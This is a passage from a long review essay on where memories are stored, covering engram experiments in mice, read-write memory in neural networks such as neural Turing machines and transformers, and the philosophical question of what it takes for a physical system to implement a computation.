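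Delamare and colleagues conclude that the nucleus stores part of the memory. In their model, the mark in the nucleus records that a neuron took part in the memory, but not a distance or a duration. The mark preserves what the synapses store, so it does not support the idea that neurons store numbers in molecules.

Cook suggests that chromatin might store memories. In his view, the clusters where cells copy genes into RNA form a pattern that could record an experience. Such a memory would need two "missing links". Signals from synapses would have to change the pattern in the nucleus, and the pattern would have to change the neuron's firing, all within about a second, the time it takes to recall something. The first link is plausible because calcium waves can reach the nucleus in under a second and restart paused copying. For the second, Cook points out that copying releases a substance that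 binds calcium. A cluster with ten active enzymes would produce about 500 molecules of it a second, which might alter a passing calcium wave and therefore the neuron's firing.

Cook presents this as speculation, and he gives no rule for turning a number into a pattern of clusters. If he is right, blocking the copying of genes should change the calcium waves and the neuron's firing. But he admits that the results would be hard to interpret, since cells use calcium for many other purposes.

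### Gershman's division of labour

As Cook summarises it, Samuel Gershman proposed in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2023) that molecules inside neurons hold the parameters of a generative model, and synapses hold those used for inference. A generative model describes how the world produces what an animal observes, such as food arriving ten seconds after a tone. Inference goes from an observation to a conclusion, such as expecting food on hearing the tone.

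On this view, practice could change an animal's synapses as it gets quicker at using what it knows, without changing the knowledge itself. This accounts for the evidence for both kinds of storage, but the brain would need a way to keep the synapses consistent with the molecules, as well as a molecular code.

### What a reading mechanism would have to do

The Lund results imply that any mechanism that reads a Purkinje cell's memory must start after a brief signal and be unaffected by what follows. It must turn the stored value into two separate delays, one for the start of the pause and one for the end, and leave the value intact for the next trial. It must also be fast, because in ferrets trained with an interval of 150 milliseconds, half the cells typically began their pause within about 20 milliseconds.

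That is too fast for a cell to read RNA one nucleotide at a time, at least if it reads RNA at the speed it makes it. Reading eleven nucleotides would take 110 milliseconds. Timing a blink requires less precision than eleven nucleotides provide, but even three, enough to encode 64 different intervals, would take 30 milliseconds. A molecule that recognised the whole string at once might be quick enough. Cells constantly read RNA to make proteins, but nobody has found anything in a neuron that turns an RNA sequence into a delay or a firing rate.

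The general memory that Gallistel and King describe would also have to make its values available to other neurons. The ferret experiments don't show that a Purkinje cell's stored interval can be used for anything besides timing the cell's pause, so they are evidence only for a stored value with one fixed use.

Gallistel and colleagues propose starting with the reactions that mGluR7 sets off, since these must lead to the stored interval before they stop the cell firing. To settle the matter, they say, researchers would artificially make the molecular change for a chosen interval in a cell that had never experienced that interval, and check whether the cell paused at the predicted time. The researchers would first have to find the molecule and work out its code.

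## Do memories depend on synapses?

Most neuroscientists look for memories in the synapses between neurons rather than inside the neurons. On the synaptic account, which goes back to Hebb, learning changes the strengths of synapses, and the new pattern of strengths is the engram, the lasting physical change that stores the memory. These changes matter for behaviour. Cardozo, Sousa and colleagues, in *Synaptic Potentiation of Engram cells is Necessary and Sufficient*, trained mice to fear a box. In the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, synapses grew stronger specifically on the neurons that had taken part in the learning. The change lasted at least a week and went away when the mice lost their fear. Disrupting it impaired recall.

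But an animal might need strong synapses to reach a memory that it stores somewhere else. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) think it is still unproven that the brain stores information only in changes of synaptic strength, which is the account's boldest claim. To refute it, researchers would have to reverse the changes in strength that came with a memory and show that the animal still had the memory. A more cautious version of the account would survive that result, because it says that a memory depends on which neurons have synapses with each other, however strong those synapses are. To refute this version, researchers would have to undo the new connections as well and show that the memory remained.

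### Making neurons respond to light

Neuroscientists can tag the neurons that were active during an experience and make them fire again later. A neuron that has just been very active turns on a gene called Fos. In mice bred for these experiments, the same activity also turns on a gene, delivered to the brain by a virus, that makes the neuron sensitive to blue light. The drug doxycycline keeps the tagging off until the experimenters need it.

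The experimenters take the mice off the drug about a day before training, then put them in a box and shock their feet. The neurons that are active during training become sensitive to light. Later, the experimenters put the mice in a different box and shine blue light into their brains through an optical fibre. The mice freeze, as frightened mice do, although nothing bad has happened to them there. Neuroscientists call the tagged neurons engram cells, but *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* points out that the term has no agreed definition.

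This method tags any neuron that was active over a period of minutes or hours. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (Pouget, Morier and colleagues, 2026) used a faster one, which tags a neuron only if it is active while a light is shining on it. The researchers tagged neurons in the hippocampus during different parts of the training. Only neurons active during the shocks, or while the mice were freezing, could later bring back the fear. Neurons active before the first shock or between bouts of freezing could not, although the researchers had tagged a similar share of them. Silencing the neurons that could bring back the fear also weakened ordinary recall.

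The light might have frightened the mice without reviving any memory. To check this, Pouget and colleagues shocked some mice as soon as they entered the box, before they could learn that it was dangerous. Activating the neurons tagged during these shocks did not make the mice freeze the next day, so the effect depends on something the mice have learned.

### Memories that only light could bring back

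In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and their colleagues used the Fos method on mice with amnesia. Neurons have to make new proteins to keep their synapses strong in the long term, so right after training they gave some mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, and gave the others saline.

| What the researchers tested | Mice given salt water | Mice given anisomycin |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses on tagged cells | Stronger than on neighbouring cells | No stronger |
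| Return to the training box | Froze | Froze much less |
| Blue light in a different box | Froze | Froze just as much |
| Connections between tagged cells in two parts of the hippocampus | More likely than with untagged cells | Also more likely |

The light didn't cure the amnesia. The mice still froze much less in the training box the next day. But the tagged cells seemed to carry information about a particular place. In another test, the researchers tagged cells while mice explored a harmless box, gave the mice anisomycin, and later shocked them elsewhere while activating those cells with light. The mice then feared the harmless box but not a third one.

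Ryan and his colleagues concluded that the memory might lie in the pattern of connections between particular cells, and that strong synapses help ordinary cues retrieve it. Trettenbrein (2016), in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*, went further and took the result to show that neither forming nor strengthening synapses is critical to forming a memory. The experiment gives some support to his claim about strengthening synapses but not to his claim about forming them, since the tagged cells were still more likely to connect with each other. The result is evidence against the bold version of the synaptic account and fits the cautious version well.

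Even the evidence about strength is less direct than it looks, because light may activate many more cells at once than an ordinary cue does. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input reaches 10, and learning raises the strength of each synapse from 0.2 to 0.5. A cue that activates 20 tagged cells delivers 10 if their synapses have been strengthened, but only 4 if the drug has kept them weak. Light that activates 60 cells delivers 12 even through weak synapses. *Feedforward inhibition lets protein synthesis inhibitors block natural but spare optogenetic recall* describes a computer model that offers another explanation. In feedforward inhibition, an incoming signal excites both its target and neurons that inhibit the target. This inhibition may block a cue that arrives through weak synapses, whereas light acts on the tagged cells directly.

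### Memories that outlast their synapses

Trettenbrein's other main example comes from the sea slug *Aplysia*. In 2014 Shanping Chen, David Glanzman and their colleagues used drugs to eliminate synapses that had grown after learning, and found that the long-term memory could still come back. Trettenbrein concludes that the memory had persisted in the cell bodies. The experiment suggests that the new synapses were not the only record of the learning. But the older synapses could also have changed during learning, so removing the new ones might not return the circuit to its untrained state.

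Trettenbrein also argues that synapses don't last long enough to hold memories. When mice learn a new movement, their neurons grow new dendritic spines, the small bumps where they receive many of their synapses. But spines also come and go when the mice aren't learning, and he says they do so fast enough that the new ones will eventually disappear. This is a surprising use of the two studies he cites, because both teams reported that some spines are stable, and one team linked these spines to lifelong memories.

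Langille and Brown (2018), in *The Synaptic Theory of Memory*, reply that each memory involves many synapses across the brain, so it can survive the loss of some of them. This can only be part of the answer, because if a memory used 1,000 synapses and lost a tenth of those remaining every month, 282 would be left after a year but only about two after five years. The brain would have to replace the lost synapses accurately or protect some of them. Langille and Brown say that spines last longer in the neocortex, where many older memories end up, than in the hippocampus. They also describe an enzyme, PKMζ, that keeps synapses strong and promotes its own production. Such an enzyme could keep a synapse strong while its proteins are replaced, but by itself it couldn't preserve a memory when the whole synapse disappears.

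Researchers in Japan recently tested this on a large scale by stimulating a group of neurons in mice to induce a state like hibernation, in which the animals' temperature and metabolism fell. *How memories may survive hibernation* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that the mice rapidly lost and regrew half of the connections in their memory centres. Their memories were intact afterwards, and the surviving synapses that the researchers had linked to a particular memory were in clusters (张, 2026, *记忆“住”在组团的神经突触结构里*). The researchers think the clusters hold the memory and the scattered synapses are dispensable. That would explain how synapses can store memories even when so many of them are lost, but the evidence is a correlation. Destroying the clusters and leaving the scattered synapses alone would be a stronger test.

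Mace and colleagues cite reports that memories survive even greater changes, including metamorphosis in insects and the regrowth of a flatworm's head. If a flatworm's memory had been only in the synapses of its old head, it would have been lost with the head. This is good evidence that something outside those synapses can preserve a memory, although the memory could be in nerves elsewhere in the body. Researchers have also transferred simple memories between sea slugs, and between worms, apparently through RNA, but nobody has yet transferred anything more complex.

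### Does learning need one kind of synaptic change?

Trettenbrein's critique also draws on experiments with rats in water mazes. Long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in synaptic strength, often depends on NMDA receptors. Drugs that block these receptors usually make it harder for rats to learn a maze. But rats that had already learned one maze could learn another while the receptors were blocked. Trettenbrein infers that the first maze taught them a skill, which required synaptic change, and that they stored the layout of the second by some other means.

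Langille and Brown answer that some synapses in the hippocampus, including some involved in spatial memory, can strengthen without NMDA receptors. The rats could therefore have stored the second maze in synapses despite the drug, but nobody has shown that they used those synapses.

The two sides end up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Trettenbrein accepts that many kinds of learning need synaptic change and admits that critics of the synaptic account have no coherent alternative. Langille and Brown say the synapse is not the sole location of memory, and call the idea of a molecular memory "correct, but incomplete". They still argue that molecules inside a neuron can't affect behaviour unless they change the signals between neurons. This is true even of the Purkinje cell that seems to time its own pauses, but it doesn't show that memories are stored in synapses, because a neuron could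 use its synapses to pass on information it stores elsewhere.

### Blocking more of the proteins

Anisomycin might have left Ryan's mice with just enough synaptic change for light to reactivate the memory. In *Protein Synthesis Blockade Prevents Fear Memory Reactivation*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied connections from the hippocampus to the amygdala, using a fluorescent label that lights up where two chosen groups of neurons form synapses. Training normally increased both the number and size of synapses between engram cells. A single injection of anisomycin prevented the increase in size but had little effect on the number. Blocking protein production for six hours prevented both changes, and light no longer brought back the fear.

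The cautious version of the synaptic account predicts this pattern. Mice whose new synapses had formed but not grown larger could recall the fear only with the help of light, and mice with neither change couldn't recall it at all.

In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) obtained the same behaviour with two drugs at once. They gave mice five shocks and then an injection of salt water, anisomycin, or anisomycin plus cycloheximide, which blocks a different step in making proteins. Two days later, they tested ordinary recall. They also put the mice in a new box and used light to stimulate the ends of the tagged axons in the amygdala.

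| Injection | Mice | Ordinary recall | Froze in response to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 9 | Normal | Yes |
| Anisomycin | 8 | Impaired | Yes |
| Both drugs | 7 | More severely impaired | No significant increase |

In the first two groups, every mouse must have frozen more with the light on, because the reported p-values are the lowest that the test can give for groups of that size. Ryan and his colleagues had found that light-driven recall also survived cycloheximide alone, which makes the failure with both drugs more striking.

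But another possible explanation is that the two drugs together left fewer neurons for the light to activate. Neurons have to make new proteins to become sensitive to light, and Kim and colleagues injected the drugs ten minutes before the substance that completes the tagging. Ryan and his colleagues had ruled this out for anisomycin by counting the tagged cells, but Kim and colleagues' main text gives no such count for their three groups. Kim and colleagues suggest that the two drugs prevented synapses from forming and growing, as the six-hour blockade had, but they didn't examine the synapses in this experiment and say they didn't test this directly.

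An older result points in the same direction. In *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*, Abdou and colleagues (2018) gave mice complete amnesia for a sound they had learned to fear. Stimulating the inputs that carried the sound to the amygdala then failed to bring the memory back. A second, linked memory that used many of the same neurons was unaffected. Strengthening or weakening the synapses specific to one memory changed recall of only that memory. If both memories used the same neurons, something more specific than a neuron had to keep them separate, and synapses are the obvious candidate. Trettenbrein might still say that each synapse gives access to a different memory inside the neuron.

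None of these experiments can distinguish a lost memory from an inaccessible one. In *A Critical Time Window of Neocortex Modulation for Remote Fear Memory*, researchers injected anisomycin into one part of rats' prefrontal cortex half an hour after training. The rats recalled less than usual on day 2 but not on day 14. When the injection came 18 hours after training, recall was normal on day 2 and poor on day 14. The first group can't have lost the memory completely, since they could recall it 12 days later. The same could be true of mice that don't respond to light. Kaang himself says in Asia Business Daily's *IBS Identifies Synaptic Strengthening Between Engram Cells* that engram cells store memories, while the connections between them can determine whether an animal recalls them.

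### Do cells that fire together wire together?

Hebb's rule suggests that neurons active in the same experience should end up with more or stronger connections to each other. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues checked this in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), using an electron microscope, which can show individual synapses. They tagged neurons in two neighbouring areas of the hippocampus and, a week after training, reconstructed blocks of tissue containing about 200,000 synapses each.

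The tagged neurons' connections were not strongly biased towards other tagged neurons. About 85% of the terminals on tagged axons made contact with untagged neurons, and the figure for untagged axons was similar. The tagged neurons also had no more spines or terminals than their neighbours.

But learning had changed their synapses in other ways. Most terminals contact a single spine, but terminals that contact several were about 1.6 times as common on tagged axons as on untagged ones. The largest contacted six spines, compared with four on untagged axons. Spines that received input from tagged axons were also about 1.3 times as large as usual, whether or not the receiving neuron was tagged. None of these changes occurred in mice that visited the box without getting shocks.

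Larger spines usually mean stronger synapses, so the results challenge Hebb's rule but not the idea that learning changes synapses. They also suggest that the change is less specific than Hebb's rule implies. If 1,000 neurons each connected to 1,000 others, Hebb's rule could set a million synaptic strengths separately. If each axon strengthened all its synapses equally, the network could set only 1,000 separately, and the change would record which neurons had been active but not which pairs had been active together.

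These findings seem to conflict with those of Ryan and Hong, who both found more connections between engram cells. The three teams studied different pathways, and the rule might differ between pathways. Uytiepo and colleagues may also have tagged too many neurons. About 9% of the neurons in the areas they studied carried the tag after training, compared with about 2.5% in untrained mice. Pouget and colleagues' results suggest that many neurons active around the time of training can't bring back the memory. An average over all the tagged neurons might not show a preference among the few that can.

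### Where a memory is and what it contains

The evidence for a role for synapses in recall is strong, and the 2026 experiments have weakened the best argument that memories can do without new ones. The case that synapses are the only store is much weaker. But even a complete victory for either side would not decide between the classical and connectionist accounts, because both synapses and molecules could hold either symbols or associations. Suppose a mouse gets five shocks in a box:

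| Where the change is | As an association | As a symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | A connection from box to fear grows stronger with each shock | A row of weak and strong synapses encodes the number 5 |
| Molecules inside a neuron | A chemical that makes the neuron respond to the box builds up with each shock | A string of RNA encodes the number 5 |

Trettenbrein moves too quickly from whether the brain uses symbols to where it stores memories. He assumes that the brain uses symbols and says the remaining task is to find the level at which it implements them. If that assumption is right, and synapses can't hold symbols, memories must be elsewhere. But finding memories outside synapses wouldn't show that they were symbols. Finding them in synapses would refute Gallistel's view of where the brain keeps its symbols, but not his view that it needs them.

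Mace and colleagues argue more generally that experiments on cells and molecules can show which parts of the brain cause a behaviour without showing what those parts represent or what procedure they carry out. For example, neuroscientists have mapped the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still can't explain well how it produces the worm's behaviour.

The usual test of memory, whether the animal freezes, makes the problem worse. Kim and colleagues' mice spent three minutes in the box before the first of five shocks, which came two minutes apart. A mouse would freeze on returning to the box whether it had stored the number and timing of the shocks or had only come to associate the box with pain.

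## Can a neural network have a read-write memory?

Engineers can inspect every value in an artificial network, whereas neuroscientists can't yet read a stored number from a mouse's brain. Engineers can therefore find out whether units and weights could provide the kind of memory that Gallistel and King think brains need. The networks that Gallistel and King criticised stored what they had learned in slowly changing weights, and recent events in activity that circulated in loops. Many later networks also have a separate store that they can add to and search during a task.

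Engineers already had one partial solution. In long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from 1997, each memory unit follows the rule

x(t + 1) = x(t) + g × i(t)

where i is the input and g is a gate that other units control. When the gate is at 0, the unit keeps its value. The loop has a gain of exactly 1, which a computer can guarantee and a neuron can't. But an LSTM has no addresses. To remember more it needs more units, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of units.

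### A controller that learns where to write

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a network, the controller, to a table of 128 memory locations. They noted that Gallistel and King had argued for addresses in the brain. At each step the controller gives every location a weight w between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Reading returns the weighted average of the contents. Writing first erases and then adds, so that a location containing m changes to

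m(1 − we) + wa

where e sets how much to erase and a is the new content. Suppose one location holds 7, its neighbour holds 4, and the controller tries to replace the 7 with a 5. With full erasure and all the weight on the first location, the 7 becomes 5 and the 4 stays as it was. With a weight of 0.9 on the first location and 0.1 on its neighbour, the contents become 5.2 and 4.1.

The designers allowed this blurring so that backpropagation could train the controller. Backpropagation depends on small changes in the weights causing small changes in the output, but a small change in the weights would usually not affect an all-or-nothing choice of location.

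The controller can choose a location by how closely its contents match a key, or by moving a set distance from the location it used last. It needs the second method because a variable may have any value, so a procedure for multiplying x by y has to find x whatever its value is.

Graves and colleagues trained the network to copy sequences of up to 20 random patterns, then tested it on longer ones. An LSTM trained on the same task broke down soon after 20 patterns. The neural Turing machine copied 50 with very few mistakes. With 120, it repeated one pattern, which put all the later ones one place late. It had learned to write each pattern in the next location, return to the start and read them back in order. In another task, it was shown an item from a list and had to produce the one that followed. It found the first item by its contents and then moved one location along, much as a machine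 with pointers adds to an address.

Two features of the design closely fit Gallistel and King's argument. First, the copying network had about 17,000 trainable parameters and would not have needed more for a larger memory, just as a Turing machine can have a longer tape without more rules. Second, a controller with no memory of its own must read from two places at once to combine two stored vectors in one step.

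### Looking up a value with attention

Transformers, which appeared in 2017, soon overtook the neural Turing machine. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector. Three learned matrices turn this vector into a query, a key and a value. The query determines which earlier tokens to read from, the key determines which queries will find this token, and the value is what they will get from it. The formula for attention is

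softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of components in each key. Multiplying a query by a key, entry by entry, and adding the products gives a score for how well they match. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, giving weights that add up to 1.

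Suppose a text contains x = 7, y = 5 and z = 9, and the network must later retrieve the value of y. For simplicity, each statement has one four-component key and a single number as its value. The query for y is (0, 4, 0, 0).

| Variable | Key | Value | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (4, 0, 0, 0) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| y | (0, 4, 0, 0) | 5 | 16 | 8 | 0.9993 |
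| z | (0, 0, 4, 0) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.0003 |

The weighted average of the values is 5.002. If the query and keys were each half as long, the score for y would be 2 instead of 8, and the average would be 5.64. In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) suggests that language models confuse variables when the variables' keys overlap or attention spreads over too many tokens, but offers no experiments to test this.

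A transformer does many such lookups in parallel in each layer, and the result of one lookup can supply the query for another in a later layer. If the text had included "w equals y", looking up w could return y, and then looking up y could return 5. Griffiths and colleagues therefore describe transformers as implementing the memory addressing that symbolic computing depends on.

| | Computer memory | Transformer attention |
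|---|---|---|
| Addressing | By the number of a cell | By the match between a query and the stored keys, which can include a token's position |
| Exactness | Returns the stored value | Returns a weighted average, close to one value if one key matches much better than the rest |
| Overwriting | Replaces the old value | Adds a new key and value and leaves the old ones in place |
| Capacity | A fixed number of cells | A fixed maximum number of tokens |
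| Persistence | Until the program changes it or the power goes off | Until the token leaves the context |

Overwriting is the largest difference. If the text later adds y = 2, there will be two keys for y. If they match the query equally well, the network will get about 3.5, the average of 5 and 2. But the keys can also carry information about position. If this raises the newer statement's score by 5, the answer will be about 2.02.

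*Memory-Augmented Neural Networks for Machine Translation* (2019) contrasts the neural Turing machine with attention-based translation networks, which have no write operation because each word's vector goes in the slot for its position. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024) nevertheless calls attention a read/write mechanism, since the result of each lookup goes into a new vector at the current token. A transformer writes in this sense, and its training shapes both what it writes and the key that will find it, but it can't change an old entry.

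A transformer can store only as much this way as fits in its context window, the most text it can use at once. Long contexts also take a lot of computation, because the network compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. When the text is gone, so are its keys and values, and the weights are the same as before.

### A tape that can only grow

A memory that can't be erased can still do everything an erasable one can, provided that it keeps a complete record. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain how a transformer can use the text it writes to simulate a Turing machine. Each new token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. For example:

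| Step | Square | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | B | +1 |
| 3 | 2 | C | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | D | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | E | +1 |

To find out what the machine reads next, the transformer adds up the moves and gets 1, so the machine is on square 1. It then finds that the machine was last on that square at step 4, and reads D. The B from step 2 is still in the record but no longer has any effect.

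This writing extends what a transformer can compute. A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that this confines it to TC⁰, the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and shuffles them many times. A finite-state machine needs only five states to follow the ball. But if this problem is outside TC⁰, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer that answers immediately can follow the ball however many shuffles there are. A transformer can do so easily if it writes down the ball's position after each shuffle.

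| Length of the text it writes first, for an input of length n | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can, and some other problems |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps up to a fixed power of n |
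| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the third and fourth results. Their constructions assume that attention divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and gives none to the rest, that a token can't attend to itself, and that the network can rescale selected parts of its vectors. They also let the number of bits of precision grow with the logarithm of the text's total length. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for unlimited text, ordinary softmax attention is enough if the network also encodes the distances between tokens.

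Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent networks need much more precision than this, about a million digits for a tape with a million symbols. The base-two logarithm of a million is about 20, so a transformer that wrote a million tokens would need some small multiple of 20 bits. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reduces this requirement to a multiple of the logarithm of 20, which is between 4 and 5.

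The same paper describes a way to shorten the record. Recording every step of a machine that went back and forth over ten squares for a million steps would produce a million tokens. If the transformer regularly replaces its record with a summary, the context has to grow only with the number of squares in use.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A real transformer has a finite context window and finite precision, so it is still formally a finite-state machine, but it can add a fact without adding a row to a table of rules.

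### Weights that change during a task

A network can also store keys and values in its connections. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1992 that a network could learn to control fast weights, which change while it works on a task. In the simplest version, storing a key k and a value v changes the weight matrix M by

ΔM = kᵀv

and a query q retrieves qM. This is Hebb's rule, and it is also Smolensky's tensor product, with the key as the role and the value as the filler. The query serves as the standard test signal that a circuit needs to read a connection's strength.

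Let the key for x be (1, 0) and the key for y be (0, 1). Storing x = 7 and y = 5 gives two weights, 7 and 5, and the query (0, 1) returns 5. Storing y = 2 the same way would add 2 to the second weight, making it 7. The delta rule, which Rescorla and Wagner used to describe how an association grows, can overwrite the old value instead. It reads the old value, 5, and changes the weight by the difference, 2 − 5 = −3, which leaves 2.

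*Key-value memory in the brain* explains that attention without softmax is equivalent to this kind of memory. The matrix stays the same size however long the text is, so long texts take less computation to process. But keys with two components can keep only two values completely separate, whereas ordinary attention stores every key and value individually.

Kazuki Irie and his colleagues proved that even slow learning can be described as key-value storage. In its first training step, the adding unit from the first section had inputs of 0.7 and 0.5, plus a fixed input of 1 for the bias. Its error was 0.28, and each weight changed by half of that, 0.14, times its input. This is equivalent to storing the value 0.14 under the key (0.7, 0.5, 1). When the same inputs return, their match with the key is 0.7² + 0.5² + 1² = 1.74, and 1.74 × 0.14 is about 0.24. Adding this to the original output of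 0.92 gives 1.16, the same output that the updated weights give.

In a related simulation, a network learned to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart with 99% accuracy. After it learned to distinguish T-shirts from trousers, its accuracy on the digits fell to 9%. The experimenters restored its ability without further training by amplifying the weight changes that came from the digits. They could do this because they knew which changes those were. The network had only the sum of all the changes, so it couldn't have retrieved one training example separately from the others. Slow weights may therefore contain a trace of every experience without being a store that later computations can search.

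### The hippocampus as an index

Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Irie argue in *Key-value memory in the brain* that brains may also separate keys from values. They propose that the hippocampus holds the keys and the neocortex holds the values, much as a book's index lists page numbers while the pages hold the text. Keys and values can then have different codes. Keys should be as distinct as possible so that similar events don't get mixed up, while values should preserve what the events were like.

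The most striking evidence comes from food-caching birds. Each of more than 100 caches had its own pattern of activity in the hippocampus, and the pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food. Even caches in the same place had different patterns. An index would produce patterns like these, although they could also contain information about what is in each cache.

An experiment on rats provides a causal test. A day after rats learned to expect a shock in one box, they froze there but not in a second box. A week later they froze in both. Briefly putting them back in the first box made their fear specific to that box again, unless they had damage to the hippocampus. Gershman and colleagues think the reminder activated the right key, but the result also fits the older view that the hippocampus stores the details of the event.

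People often know that they know something before they can recall it. They take less time to judge whether they can answer a trivia question than to answer it, which makes sense if they can match a query to a key without retrieving the value. When people learn two overlapping routes, the hippocampal patterns for the shared part become less similar, until they are less alike than the patterns for parts that differ. The theory predicts that if only the keys have changed, this effect should be reversible in long-term memory, but nobody has tested this.

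It is less clear how a brain would learn good keys. Artificial networks learn them by backpropagation. One alternative uses fixed, random patterns that grid cells help to generate. In simulations, such a memory gets worse gradually as it fills up, like human memory, instead of failing suddenly.

### Bundles and control neurons

In *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory*, van Gils, Sommers and colleagues (2026) built a network of simulated neurons that stores each object as a bundle of attributes. When the network receives the words "big", "blue" and "square", a free memory neuron becomes active and its connections to those words quickly strengthen. Memory neurons inhibit one another, so normally only one stays active. A small blue triangle activates a different memory neuron.

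If the next word is "blue", both memories match. The neurons in a second pool don't inhibit one another, so both memories stay active, and this switches on a control neuron for ambiguity. That neuron stops the competition until another word, such as "small", resolves the ambiguity, and the network then recalls "triangle". Of three more control neurons, one responds to new objects, one responds to familiar objects, and one clears the current memory between sentences.

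The model got over 95% right on each of 14 tasks. Removing the connections of one part at a time showed what each contributed:

| Part disconnected | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity neuron | Could not distinguish two objects with a shared attribute |
| Suppression neuron | Merged different objects into one memory |
| Novelty neuron | Failed every task |
| Familiarity neuron | No effect on any task |

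Six memory neurons and 28 attributes give 168 possible bindings, and so about 10⁵¹ possible states, yet the network can change one bundle without changing the others. Gallistel and King claimed this advantage for registers, and the model gets it from fast synaptic change.

The tasks are a weak test of whether brains work this way, because van Gils and colleagues designed them along with the model and tuned the model's settings by hand. Testing the model's predictions would be more informative. It predicts that in the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus selects one memory while an area called CA3 keeps several candidates active. It also predicts that a neuron that already holds a memory responds differently to chemical signals of novelty than a free neuron does.

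The model's language has no subjects or objects, so the network can't distinguish a man biting his dog from the dog biting the man, and doesn't yet answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's original challenge. It also can't activate a chosen memory without a cue, or go through its memories one by one, as a computer can by counting through addresses.

### Were Gallistel and King right?

The comparison between the neural Turing machine and the LSTM is good evidence for Gallistel and King's view that some computations benefit greatly from an addressable store, because both networks were trained on the same task. The success of transformers is less direct evidence, because memory may be only part of the reason for it. Transformers are also easier to train in parallel than recurrent networks, and they have grown enormously.

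But these networks also show that a connectionist system can have a read-write memory. Transformers learn through backpropagation what to store and how to find it, and fast weights hold values in the connections themselves. Attention requires more than simple units that add up weighted inputs, because it multiplies activations by one another, but Smolensky's connectionist networks also did this in 1990. A connectionist can therefore agree with Gallistel and King that computing requires a read-write memory and reject their claim that neural networks can't provide one.

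The memory comes from the design of these networks and not from the computer they run on, because networks without an addressable store can be simulated on the same computers. But the computer does keep every stored number intact for as long as the network needs it. A brain has to do this with cells and molecules, and the key-value and bundle models leave most of that problem unsolved. In the bundle model, the strengthened connections fade so that memory neurons can be reused. This works for remembering what was said during a conversation, but not for a jay's memory of its caches, which has to last for months.

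## What would show that a network implements classical computation?

The designers of a neural Turing machine build in its memory, so researchers don't need an experiment to find it. But networks learn procedures that nobody designed, and in most networks these are spread over thousands of unlabelled activations. To find out whether such a network runs a classical program, researchers first need to know what would count as running one.

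### Can a rock add?

One answer is that a system runs a program if someone can match its states, in order, with the program's states. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this test is far too easy to pass. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out his argument. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it passes through seven different states, one for each minute. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam labels the rock's first, third, fifth and seventh states A and the others B. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the program requires. The rock would also count as adding 7 and 5 if someone labelled four of its states with the four steps of the sum.

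Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, makes a similar claim about the wall behind him. He says that some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same form as the word processor WordStar, so the wall is running WordStar. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels fit only what actually happened. If the adding machine's first cell had held 9 instead of 7, the machine would have produced 14, but nothing about the rock corresponds to this. A mapping must therefore also hold for states that didn't occur. Whenever the system is in a state labelled P, however it got there, it must go on to the state that follows P in the program.

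This condition is still too weak for programs whose states have no parts. One machine might answer 0 to every number, while another tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the first machine also records its inputs, each possible record is a different state, and someone can label it with the state the prime tester would have reached. Chalmers shows that if the first machine also has a dial to supply extra states, it counts as running the prime tester's program.

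Chalmers's solution is to describe programs by states that have parts, like the cells of a memory. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the system, and the program's rules must hold for every combination of the parts' states. A system could meet these requirements without really running the program only if every part recorded the state of all the others. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers admits that such a system, if it could exist, would still wrongly count as running the program.

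Searle expected that a stricter definition would stop walls from running WordStar. His deeper objection is that 0s and 1s are not physical features, because somebody has to decide what counts as a 0. Chalmers grants that people choose which of a system's many programs to describe, but says they don't choose whether the description is true. That seems right, because once someone has said which voltages count as 1, the wiring determines whether the machine carries digits correctly.

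### Swapping states between two sums

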